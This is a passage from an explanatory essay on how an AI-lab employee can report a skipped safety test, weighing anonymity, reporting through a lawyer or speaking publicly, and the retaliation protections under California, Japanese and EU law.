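Anonymity can make retaliation harder to prove, because an employee who sues usually has to show that her employer knew or suspected that she had made a report. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend a test that favours employees, under which she would have to show only that her report contributed to the punishment. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Even under this test, she may fail at the first step if the company can plausibly say that it did not know or suspect who made the report.

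Some laws presume that a punishment soon after a report is retaliation. Ganz and Koch recommend a period of 90 days, following California's SB 497. Japan's period is a year, but for a report to an authority or another outsider, it starts only when the employer learns of the report. In English translation, the Japanese law requires the employer to know that a report "has been made", but it's unclear whether the employer must also know who made it. If so, the presumption won't help a source whose employer can plausibly deny knowing who she was.

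A source can prepare for this by giving a lawyer a dated account of what she reported and to whom. The account could later prove that she was the source, but not that the lab knew. If the lab's search tool had listed her as a likely source, a court might order the lab to hand over that result. Ganz and Koch would also protect people whom an employer mistakes for whistleblowers, which would help a colleague who loses her job over someone else's report.

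Anonymous reports can be hard to follow up. According to NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026), 55% of reports at the median organisation in 2025 were anonymous, and only 31% of anonymous sources returned to the system, up from 26% the year before. If an investigator asks which test the lab skipped and the source never logs in again, the inquiry may end there. OpenAI warns in its policy that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

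NAVEX also says that investigations of named reports are generally shorter, which matters if a model is due to launch in two weeks. These figures come from a company that sells hotlines, and many of the reports concern ordinary workplace disputes. A source who checks the mailbox regularly avoids much of the problem.

**Legal protection.** Whether the law protects a source depends on who receives the report, what it is about and whether she gives her name. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California's main whistleblower statute protects employees who report a violation of the law to the government or inside the company, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. A federal law also gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, if they do it only to report or investigate a suspected violation.

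Neither protection would cover the researcher if she sent the schedule to a newspaper. Ganz and Koch call legal protection for public disclosure "unprecedented in the US" and don't recommend that lawmakers attempt it. EU law does protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. From 2 August 2026, those protections extend to reports of AI Act violations, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026).

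The researcher's legal protection could depend heavily on what she reports. If the skipped test is part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires the lab to follow, she can report a violation of state law. California's older statute might then protect her even if she isn't one of SB 53's covered employees. If the test was only a custom at the lab, she may have to rely on SB 53's narrower protection for covered employees who report a catastrophic risk.

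An anonymous source must meet a higher standard under Japan's Act. Someone who reports to an authority in writing, with her name, address and reasons, only has to "consider" that wrongdoing has occurred or is about to occur. If she leaves out her name, she needs reasonable grounds to believe it.

### Anonymous, through a lawyer, or in public?

An anonymous source can give her name later, but she can't take it back once she has. The possible losses at an AI lab are unusually large. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which engineers at Anthropic have median pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in shares or similar rewards. Staff who aren't US citizens may also lose their right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs, which makes it hard to pursue a claim in court. Mark MacGann, who leaked internal documents from Uber and later went public,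 told GIJN that becoming a named whistleblower "completely transforms your life", and advises others to stay anonymous.

Anonymous disclosures can still have an effect. In August 2025, Reuters published internal Meta rules that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. AIWI attributes the disclosure to an anonymous employee. Meta confirmed the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. The employee's reputation mattered little because the document was convincing by itself. Anonymity works best in cases like this, particularly if many people had access to the document and the source doesn't need to explain it.

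A lawyer is more useful when the evidence needs explaining or the legal position is unclear. The lawyer can contact a regulator without naming the source, pass on questions and answers for months, and check what the source's contract forbids. Their conversations are normally privileged, and the trade-secret immunity covers them if the source is reporting a suspected violation. In 2024, current and former OpenAI employees had their lawyers write to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's non-disclosure agreements. GIJN reported that most people who have asked Psst for help so far wanted to speak to a lawyer right away.

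The lawyer has to be independent, because a company's own lawyers have to act in its interest. But even an independent lawyer can't enlarge the anonymity set. If the regulator asks the lab about the waiver, the lab will still suspect the same twelve people.

Speaking openly makes the most sense for someone the lab would identify anyway. If only the researcher and the head of the launch team knew about the waiver, anonymity would hide little from the lab but could make it harder to prove that the lab had punished her for reporting. If she reported to the attorney general under her own name and someone told the lab, that would establish when the lab learned she had made the report. She could also answer technical questions herself, and her colleagues wouldn't fall under suspicion.

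Speaking openly is also easier after leaving a lab, or in a group. Several former OpenAI employees signed their names to a 2024 open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Two of them, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, later worked at Anthropic, according to AIWI. So a public dispute with one lab doesn't always end a career in the industry, though people who couldn't find another job are less likely to appear in such accounts.

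Staff who give their names when reporting inside the company also take a risk. AIWI cites SEC figures in which 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had the people in 95% of documented retaliation cases. These are different groups, so the figures can't be used to calculate the exact added risk. But an employer can more easily punish someone for a report if it knows who made it.

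The researcher is one of twelve people who opened the schedule, she may have a violation of SB 53 to report, and someone will need to explain to an outsider why the test mattered. She should probably see an independent lawyer, on her own phone and her own time, before she contacts the reporter. If the lawyer thinks the law protects a report to the attorney general, she can start there and still go to the press later. If the lawyer concludes that the lab broke no law, the state may be unable to act. The newspaper would then offer her a better chance of being heard, but little legal protection if the lab found out.
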